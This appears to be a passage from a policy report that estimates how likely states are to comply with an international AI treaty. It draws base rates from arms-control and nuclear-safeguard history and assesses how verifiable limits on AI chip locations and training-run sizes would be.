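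Scholars disagree about how much the sanctions mattered. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters a deliberate violator whether or not sanctions follow, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. Downs and colleagues reply that when the gains from cheating are large, it is naive to expect transparency to work without sanctions. The tanker case can't settle this, because the equipment rules introduced transparency and sanctions together.

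Incentives to inspect also differed. Inspectors in oil-exporting states could catch violations of the 1/15,000 limit quite easily, since a tanker that arrives with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its oil. But it isn't clear why those states would spend money to catch ships that had polluted other countries' beaches. A provision can be verifiable in principle but go unchecked because the states best placed to check it have little to gain.

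The tanker study is good evidence that parties will keep an expensive rule when violations are easy to find and costly to the violator. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from detection alone. It also compares only two sets of rules, however many ships it covers.

### Evidence that points less clearly

Governments will break trade rules even when violations are easy to see. Downs and colleagues list examples under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade agreement: European subsidies to oilseed producers, American quotas on sugar, and Japanese restrictions on imported beef and citrus. Foreign exporters could easily discover these without inspectors. Governments adopted such measures because protected industries rewarded them politically, and members used the agreement's formal sanctions only once in its history. High verifiability did little to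 prevent violations when the political reward was large and punishment was unlikely.

Scholars disagree about how successful the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call its limits on building the largest warships the most successful attempt at arms control between the world wars, and note that governments could check them reliably through espionage. Downs and colleagues write that no arms control agreement has had more compliance problems. Japan's cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. Both judgements could be right, because some of the treaty's limits were easier to check than others. Spies can count the battleships under construction, but they can't easily tell a cruiser that is a fifth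 too heavy from a legal one.

The G7, a group of large democracies whose leaders make joint promises every year, offers far more cases. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades how well members keep a selection of these promises. *G7 performance on climate change*, in G7 France: The Évian Summit, published for the 2026 summit, reports an average of 78% over all years and subjects. The 103 climate promises that the group has graded average only 74%, so that is the right baseline for judging features of climate promises. Those with a deadline average 76%, 2 percentage points above the baseline, and those that refer to the United Nations climate convention average 5 points above it.

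The gain from deadlines is probably a little larger than it looks, because the 74% average includes the promises that had deadlines. If half of them did, the rest averaged 72%, for a gap of 4 points. That is still small compared with the other variation in the data. Compliance with climate promises averaged 100% for those made in 1998 and 40% for those made in 1999. For the 2025 summit, the group graded 20 promises after six months, and G7 France: The Évian Summit reports scores from 25% on trade to 100% on quantum technology.

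Earlier statistical studies disagree about how a promise's wording affects compliance. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reviews several. One-year deadlines seemed to improve compliance with health promises, while longer deadlines seemed to reduce it. In a study of 39 climate promises, those that referred to international law had lower compliance, which seems at odds with the newer figure for the climate convention. In the same study, Canada complied less with promises that had numerical targets.

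The data are even less helpful on binding language. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a statement counts as a commitment only if it uses politically binding wording, such as "pledge" but not "welcome". The manual also distinguishes verbs with high and low binding force, but the published climate averages don't separate the two, so they can't show whether stronger wording improves compliance.

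The 78% is an average score, not the share of promises kept. The group scores each member from −1 to +1 and converts the average to a percentage, so a score of 0 becomes 50%. An average of 75% could mean that members fully kept three quarters of their promises and got −1 on the rest, or that they fully kept half and got 0 on the other half. The group also picks priority promises instead of drawing a random sample. Since most of these promises concern public acts by friendly governments, comparing their wording mostly tests the rubric's first question, about countable units, and provides little evidence about hidden violations.

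Evidence could also affect compliance with human rights agreements through the courts. *Best Evidence* (Lupu 2013) argues that independent domestic courts help enforce these agreements, but that their power depends on overcoming information problems. If so, governments would be expected to keep rights provisions better where violations leave evidence that a court can use. A newspaper ban is easy to document, for example, but torture usually happens in secret. This would support the method's basic assumption that verifiable rules are better kept, although a rival state, unlike a domestic judge, can't order a government to produce documents.

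### How governments' choices shape the record

Governments choose which promises to make, so a high compliance rate in any of these records may show only that they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues explain this problem with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms the music. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

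For verifiability, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments mostly sign obligations that they expect to keep.
2. They tend to leave out activities that they can't verify.
3. They refuse inspections that would expose valuable secrets, even where those inspections would make a promise verifiable.
4. The promises that they sign despite being hard to verify are therefore mostly ones that few parties want to break.

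If all four are true, a clean record among hard-to-verify promises says little about how a tempted state would behave.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with 100% tariffs. Both gain from cutting them together, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Where punishment is weak, governments will therefore mostly agree on shallow cuts and keep to them.

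The historical examples fit reasonably well. The first SALT agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based long-range missiles at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. The Montreal Protocol has a famously good record, but most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified it. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some deeper agreements had no enforcement provisions, such as START I, which cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30%. But they doubt it was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

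Negotiators sometimes leave out of a treaty what would be hard to verify. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have required inspections of suspicious sites. Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical expert's estimate. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, and the two governments did not agree to limit the size of those tests until 1974. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty likewise did not restrict research.

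Because the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, its compliance record covers only the tests that were easier to detect. If it had banned underground tests without inspections, a forecaster would now have a case of a hard-to-verify provision that both superpowers badly wanted to break.

**Refusing inspections.** Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors looking for banned weapons on a base may also learn how to attack it. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had banned weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor without the other's help, and the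 superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where the risk to their security seemed mild.

Better technology may not remove this obstacle. Daley argues that the analysis that detects a prohibited AI training run could also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A government that fears this will provide less data, which brings back the uncertainty.

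The fourth premise follows from the others, but governments also choose how much verification to include. Vaynman (2026), a book on arms control between adversaries, finds that states expecting deception took a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification, while states that had already relied on informal understandings settled for light monitoring. Heavily verified agreements may therefore include more parties inclined to cheat, which would make verification look less effective than it is. This is another reason to score how verifiable a provision is instead of how much verification the parties agreed to.

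### Temptation as a second variable

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how detection and temptation interact. One state promises not to arm, and the other can watch only from outside. A deal of this kind can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance the other side detects secret arming in a given period, and λ is the chance the arming succeeds in that period, at which point everyone notices. G is what the state would gain by becoming newly armed, k is the cost of trying, and S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater stands to lose. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the temptation to arm.

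Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2 and k = 0.1, all invented values. If G is 10, the deal holds only if the chance of detection is at least 39% per period. If G is 2.5, it holds even when that chance is zero. More generally, parties can keep a promise that nobody can check when they have little to gain from cheating.

| | Little temptation | Strong temptation |
|---|---|---|
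| Easy to check | No nuclear explosions in Antarctica: parties would probably comply anyway | Tanker equipment: owners complied when a violation could stop the ship |
| Hard to check | No nuclear weapons on the seabed: a clean record without much checking | Tanker discharge limits: captains often broke them |

The clean record of the 1971 Seabed Treaty is weak evidence about whether hard-to-verify rules are kept. No violation is publicly known, although the treaty provides for little verification and the ocean floor is vast and invisible to satellites. But a nuclear power that wants to hide missiles under water can legally put them in submarines, which can move and come home for repairs. A launcher fixed to the seabed would be harder to maintain and useless once an enemy had found it. Most parties have no nuclear weapons. If the forecaster counts only parties that are able and tempted to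 violate the treaty, it may contribute no cases to the base rate.

An invented example shows how far selection can distort a comparison. Suppose governments could make 400 promises, 100 of each type, and sign only those that seem safe.

| Type of promise | Signed | Signed and kept | Would keep if they signed all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, little temptation | 60 | 57 | 95 |
| Easy to check, strong temptation | 40 | 32 | 80 |
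| Hard to check, little temptation | 60 | 57 | 95 |
| Hard to check, strong temptation | 5 | 2 | 40 |

If governments had signed every promise, they would have kept 87.5% of those that are easy to check and 67.5% of those that are hard to check. Among the promises they did sign, the rates are 89% and 91%. The signed record doesn't show the benefit of verifiability because the effect is concentrated among tempting promises, and only five promises in the record are both tempting and hard to check.

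The tanker study is more informative than its small size suggests because the temptation to break the rules was strong for both sets. Comparing them therefore holds temptation roughly constant while verifiability varies. Shipping states had also opposed the equipment rules, so it is hard to argue that they chose them because they were easy to follow.

A forecaster therefore needs to record temptation as well as verifiability, and can estimate it from the treaty's depth. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing what the treaty requires with what states were doing when they signed it, or with the trend up to then. A limit above what a state already planned to build creates little temptation, while one that stops an active programme creates a lot. The measure is crude because it misses states whose plans change later, but a forecaster can apply it using only documents from before the outcome.

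### When a forecast can take the signature as given

A good reply to the selection argument is that forecasters usually want to know whether states would keep a treaty they had signed, so promises that nobody signed are irrelevant. Cautious states kept risky promises out of past treaties and will presumably keep them out of the next one too. In the invented example, the right starting point for a signed promise that is hard to check is therefore 91%, and 67.5% would be far too pessimistic.

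The reply works as long as governments sign the new treaty for the same sorts of reasons as the old ones. An AI treaty might be different, because public fear after a serious accident could push governments into promises they would normally refuse. If they signed 50 of the tempting, hard-to-check promises in the example instead of five, they would keep 77 of 110 hard-to-check promises, and the rate would fall from 91% to 70% without any change in the checks.

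A government's temptation to break a treaty can also grow after it signs. Downs and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation regime showed signs of fraying as the relative cost of nuclear weapons fell. Daley makes a similar point about AI. Two governments that expect a long race may value early warning of each other's progress, but if one comes to believe that a large lead would be decisive and lasting, it has much less reason to cooperate than when it signed.

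The reply doesn't help a negotiator who wants to know whether adding inspections would improve compliance. That is a causal question, and past treaties with inspections differ from those without them in who signed and how much the signatories distrusted each other. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the effect of inspections by subtracting one group's compliance rate from the other's.

For AI, depth is likely to be the biggest difficulty. A treaty that stopped American and Chinese companies from training more powerful models would make both countries give up something they are pursuing at great expense. Most of the promises behind the high average compliance rates required far smaller sacrifices. The closest matches for such a provision are past promises that were about as easy to check and about as tempting to break, though there are only a handful of them.

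## Limits on the number and location of AI chips

Of all the parts of AI development, chips most resemble the weapons in older arms control treaties, because inspectors can count them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") to be kept in a declared facility that other parties can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as a group if they share a building, are linked by fast cables, or work together over a network. Smaller groups may stay where they are, as long as nobody combines or moves them to avoid monitoring.

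The draft does not cap the total number of chips, although its Executive Council could cap annual production. Companies would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. The limit of 16 chips is a compromise, because a higher limit would make hidden training faster and a lower one would be harder to enforce. With 16 chips, a training run of the size the draft prohibits would take about two years.

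### Checking the declared chips

Each party would have 120 days to find its groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise, a government could report working chips as scrap and hide them.

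Inspectors then check the register against the chips in the building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear inspection methods to do this. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the register, and the operator has to produce those chips. If 5% of the chips in a large data centre are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same reasoning, and aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material.

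Sampling detects missing chips but not extra ones. To find extra chips, inspectors count what is in the server rooms, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody can sneak chips out. They also examine some chips for tampering and leave cameras behind. MIRI thinks inspectors could start doing most of this almost immediately. Chips could eventually confirm their own location by replying to servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far a chip is from each server. But a capable government could extract the secret key from a chip and use it to fake the replies.

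New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to a declared facility. Baker suggests putting meters on the chip-making machines, checking what the factories buy, and stationing monitors at the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. China's growing domestic chip industry makes tracking harder, because monitors would need the same access to Chinese factories.

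### Searching for undeclared chips

How hard a secret site is to find depends mostly on its size. The table combines estimates by Scher and colleagues with the power the chips alone would use, at 700 watts per H100.

| Chips (H100s) | Power | Difficulty of finding the site | When authorities would have registered sites this large | Time to reach the draft's training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
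| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | 70 kW | Becoming difficult | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | 11 kW | Difficult | Year 2 | 2 years |

Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of the largest data centres. A government might hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. For smaller sites, investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants in the smuggling trade, interviews with people such as cooling technicians, and whistleblowers. These methods produce suspicions, which inspectors can confirm or dismiss by visiting the site.

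Smuggling leaves a large gap in sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on the chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many buildings. This approach works well for chips that leave the factory after monitoring begins, but it can't account for those already on the black market.

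The draft gives parties 120 days to declare every group above the limit, but its own timetable runs into the second year for the smallest groups. A government that did its best could therefore miss the deadline, and a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a violation. The draft also has the Executive Council approve inspections of suspicious sites, so if the American and Chinese vetoes cover these approvals, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

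### Scoring the two provisions

Under the draft's limit, each declared facility must hold exactly the chips on its register, and no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents may exist anywhere else. With today's instruments, these two separate promises score as follows.

| Question | Declared chips | Undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Countable unit | 2: the register lists individual chips | 1: there is a number, but parties could dispute whether scattered chips form a group |
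| 2. Trace visible from outside | 1: a lorry or a drop in power use may reveal a removal, but outsiders could miss it | 1: large sites are conspicuous, small ones are not |
| 3. Distinguishable from permitted activity | 2: inspectors compare the chips with the register | 1: ordinary data centres remain legal, so someone has to look inside |
| 4. Access without exposing secrets | 1: counting reveals no code, but armed forces and intelligence agencies would restrict entry | 1: a search could lead to any military site, and states would limit access |
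| 5. Detection in time | 2: cameras could reveal a removal before the chips were running elsewhere | 0: 1,000 hidden chips could finish a prohibited training run in 12 days |
| Total | 8 (high) | 4 (medium) |

Each total is the minimum for its class, so losing one point on any question would move either provision down a class. The score for undeclared chips also depends on the size of site the forecaster assumes. A site with 100,000 chips would get 2 points on question 2 and probably 1 on question 5, because other governments would notice the construction, for a total of 6. A site with 100 chips would get no points on question 2, for a total of 3, which is in the low class.

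Mature instruments would help a little. If chips could reliably report their location, inspectors would need to enter sensitive buildings less often, and declared chips would score 9. Undeclared chips would score 5, because inspectors would be alerted sooner when a new chip stopped reporting. Older and smuggled chips would still lack a device to report their location.

### How states kept limits on countable weapons

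The closest precedents for declared chips are treaties that limited the number or size of large weapons. Most of the record for SALT I, the INF Treaty and START I comes from Baker.

| Treaty | Obligation | Checks | Recorded violations of the limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Limits on the tonnage of warships | Inventories, notice of replacements, espionage | Oversized Japanese and Italian cruisers and American aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice in 1934; limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
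| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence | None on the number of launchers | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Declarations, inspections, monitors at missile plants, satellites | A Russian cruise missile | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
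| START I (1991) | At most 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Declarations, inspections, shared flight-test data, satellites | None on the final ceilings | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Declarations, inspections, satellites | Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 | Expired in February 2026 |

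There were also two smaller disputes, neither of them about the number of weapons. Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of using former missile facilities in ways that SALT I prohibited, and Russia questioned whether the United States had destroyed enough stages of one type of missile under START I.

**Russia's INF missile.** The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a new prohibited missile. Russia denied this and made counter-accusations, some of which Baker considers tenuous, such as the claim that American drones counted as cruise missiles. By Baker's account, the American accusation came about five years after development began, though it may have been impossible to tell that the missile violated the treaty until late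 in its testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States therefore probably found the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage from it, but couldn't make Russia stop.

**New START.** Inspections under New START worked much like the chip checks Baker proposes. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. They could check up to ten missiles a year. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia barred them in August 2022, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. It stopped sending data but said it would still keep to the limits.

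The United States then had to judge Russian compliance largely from outside Russia. According to Lawfare, the United States could not determine whether Russia kept to the warhead limit in 2022, but thought it probably did in 2023. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. It also found, with high confidence, that there was no large-scale violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the finding of a possible excess rested on American intelligence systems, not inspections.

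Russia clearly broke its promises to admit inspectors and share data, but probably kept its promise on the number of weapons for most or all of the treaty's life. A forecaster who scored the treaty as a whole would miss this difference. A government could likewise close its data centres to inspectors while still obeying a limit on chips. Satellites could still show that the buildings were there, but not whether a few thousand chips had left them.

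New START's expiry was not a violation, because its terms allowed no extension beyond 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The treaty still had no replacement in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

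None of the five treaties is still in force, and the longest-lived, the INF Treaty, lasted 31 years. Scher and colleagues think their agreement might have to last for decades. The forecast therefore needs separate estimates of the chance that the treaty survives and the chance that parties comply while it is in force.

### Secret nuclear facilities

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent for the problem of undeclared chips. States without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Under the standard agreement, inspectors visit declared facilities, measure the material and compare it with the state's accounts. They can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice they do so only when they already have credible evidence of a violation.

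Baker found that these safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built them while the standard agreement was in force. The IAEA concluded that a building in Syria had very likely been a nuclear reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it. Inspectors had more success in North Korea, where they found on their first visits that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

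Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most states without nuclear weapons have since adopted. It lets IAEA inspectors visit almost any location and take samples. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material. Using these powers, the IAEA found unexplained uranium particles at three sites in Iran.

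Even with the protocol, inspectors need someone to tell them where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers after the war. An AI treaty would probably depend just as heavily on national intelligence. That would be awkward if only American agencies could find a Chinese site.

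Clearing a country of suspicion is also slow. At the end of 2021, both agreements were in force in 132 states, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Detection is not compliance

Baker's most encouraging finding is that, in each of three groups of nuclear treaties, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. The groups are the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the test bans. The finding is about whether the systems caught violations, not how often violations happened, so it doesn't show that states keep well-verified promises.

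The INF missile shows the difference between successful monitoring and compliance. Baker tentatively counts it as a success for American monitoring, but it was a serious failure of compliance. North Korea's six nuclear tests are an even clearer example. The global network of test sensors detected all of them, which is strong evidence that the sensors work. But the tests aren't evidence about compliance, because North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

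The detection record is also limited evidence. The Additional Protocol has faced one serious test, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it. A perfectly hidden programme would not appear in the record. Baker argues that there are probably few such programmes, since states that want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige have reason to announce them. A government training a secret AI model might have no such reason, because it could use the model without telling anyone.

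### Compliance rates for declared chips

The forecaster has to choose a unit to count and decide how to treat New START before calculating a base rate from the five weapons treaties. The table includes only violations of the weapon limits, not of the duty to admit inspectors. It counts only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia as parties to the four later treaties, and five parties to the naval treaty, three of which built oversized ships.

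| Unit | Cases | Kept, if Russia complied with New START | Kept, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Party to a treaty | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 (62%) |
| Treaty, without the naval limits | 4 | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| Party to a treaty, without the naval limits | 8 | 7 (88%) | 6 (75%) |
| Party-year, without the naval limits | 104 | 94 (90%) | 93 (89%) |

The party-year row counts each year a limit applied once for each of the two parties. The limits applied for 5 years under SALT I, 31 under the INF Treaty, and 8 each under START I and New START. The row counts Russia as violating the INF Treaty from 2009, five years before the United States accused it, until the treaty ended. The row looks reassuring mainly because the INF Treaty contributes 62 of the 104 party-years.

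It is safer to report the compliance rate both with and without the naval limits. There is a good argument for excluding them, since spies found it hard to judge a ship's weight and the tonnage limits would therefore probably fall in the medium class. But anyone making that argument today already knows that excluding the naval limits raises the compliance rate.

For a treaty led by the United States and China, the party rows are the most useful. Every party in them was a major military power, so none lacked the means to violate. It is less certain that they were tempted to, since the SALT I freeze required little sacrifice from either side. With so few cases, these rates also need the small-sample correction described in a later section.

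### Compliance rates for undeclared chips

Nuclear safeguards have more parties but hardly any more violators. About 185 states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Baker cites a count of seven that pursued them while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. All but South Korea and Yugoslavia had undeclared facilities. The last column shows how the same seven states treated the material at their declared sites.

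| Unit | Cases | No known undeclared facility | No known large diversion from a declared facility under safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | About 185 | 180 (97%) | 185 (100%) |
| Party that pursued nuclear weapons | 7 | 2 (29%) | 7 (100%) |

The 97% compliance rate is far too optimistic for the United States and China, because most of the 185 states have no nuclear programme to hide. The 29% rate is too pessimistic, because it covers only seven states that tried to get a bomb and leaves out every government that was tempted but decided against it. If a researcher working from documents of the time found 20 states that were both able and tempted, including these seven, and no further violators, the rate would be 75%. Nobody seems to have made that count for this purpose, and it would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the scores.

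The last column shows that governments that wanted a bomb didn't take large amounts of material from facilities that inspectors were watching. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did, and North Korea left the treaty before it acquired weapons. Most of these states built secret facilities instead. Compliance at declared sites may therefore have been excellent partly because cheating elsewhere was easier.

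If the same happens with chips, good inspections at declared data centres will push violations towards undeclared ones. A forecaster shouldn't treat compliance with the two provisions as independent, or take a clean register as strong evidence that a country has no hidden chips.

### Where chips differ from missiles and uranium

The matches are weakest where the physical objects differ. Missiles are large and few in number. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a 1% error would have been about 16 warheads, too few to change the military balance. If a country declared five million H100-equivalents, a 1% error would be 50,000 chips, which could complete a training run of the prohibited size in less than six hours. Chip limits therefore need much more accurate counting than warhead limits did.

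Chips also leave less evidence than nuclear equipment does. Inspectors can find uranium particles in a building long after the equipment has gone, but removing servers leaves only an empty room with a good electricity supply. Undeclared chips are therefore harder to verify than undeclared nuclear facilities, though both probably belong in the medium class.

Unlike long-range missiles, AI chips could make money for thousands of companies, any of which might cheat. The draft requires each government to ensure that everyone in its territory complies, so a government could break the treaty because a company hid some servers. Nuclear power is a better comparison here than missiles, since private companies run many of the facilities that the IAEA inspects. But Baker's estimate that chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones assumed between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide.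 A limit of 16 chips would cover far more sites unless governments first moved the chips into fewer buildings.

Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, so inspectors would constantly have to register new chips and witness the destruction of old ones, whereas a missile can sit in its silo for decades. But if monitors controlled the factories, a government that hid 100,000 chips on the first day would find it hard to replace them as they failed, and the stockpile would lose much of its value. The risk of a large hidden stockpile is therefore greatest in the first few years, and a forecaster should give those years a lower chance of compliance than later ones. Better algorithms could cancel the later drop in risk by letting the same old chips train more capable models.

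## Caps on the size of training runs

A limit on chips controls where they are but not what they compute, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also caps training runs. In simplified form, it bars parties from conducting or permitting runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires neither for smaller runs.

The ban and the approval duty are separate obligations. To get approval, a developer would have to estimate the run's total FLOP and let the treaty's technical body see all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars, so not every run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be a violation.

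The ban is slightly below the level of strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### From chips to operations

The size of a training run follows from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, a low-precision number format. Scher and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in practice, a utilisation rate they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

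The chip limit supports the cap. No one may keep more than sixteen H100s together without monitoring, so anyone who wants to break the ban in less than two years needs either a declared data centre or an illegal group of chips. The limit does much less to support the approval duty, because a legal, unmonitored group can cross the lower threshold in about a week, and counting chips won't reveal it.

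### What counts as one run

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The definition includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but leaves room for dispute.

A run distributed across many buildings is still a single run, though no building's records show its total operations. Successive runs are harder to classify. The draft separately caps post-training, meaning any training after pretraining, at 10²³ FLOP. This cap is aimed at existing models, 50 to 100 of which had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. But the definition leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. If they are counted separately, a developer could add 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP through twenty post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each without exceeding the cap. Capping each model's total would close this gap.

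Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Producing those answers takes computation but changes no parameters, so under the draft's wording that computation probably doesn't count toward the cap. A developer could distil from a large model that existed before the treaty and stay well below the cap. In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model produces many attempts at a task and training then rewards the good ones. The draft covers this process by name, but parties could still disagree about whether to count the operations that produced the attempts.

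Even ordinary pretraining has two possible totals, because chips often repeat operations to save memory and the repeats may or may not be counted. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At that ratio, the chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a run declared as 8 × 10²³, and whether the run broke the ban would depend on which figure the treaty uses.

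Algorithmic progress causes a different problem, because it reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If that continued for three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP now. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the technical body would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 27 days. A fixed cap therefore becomes easier to comply with but less useful, and a falling cap becomes harder to verify. The forecaster should say whether the forecast is for a fixed cap or a falling one.

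### Checking declared data centres

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it could help to check a cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
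| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computation, which should match the declared work | Checking the declared work probably requires a separate, trusted computing cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
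| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal a hidden project | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect violators could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, so an early treaty would depend heavily on them.

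The six layers are also meant for violations larger than the smallest ones the draft bans. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. At the speed used above, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A system that reliably caught a run of that size could still miss one just above the cap.

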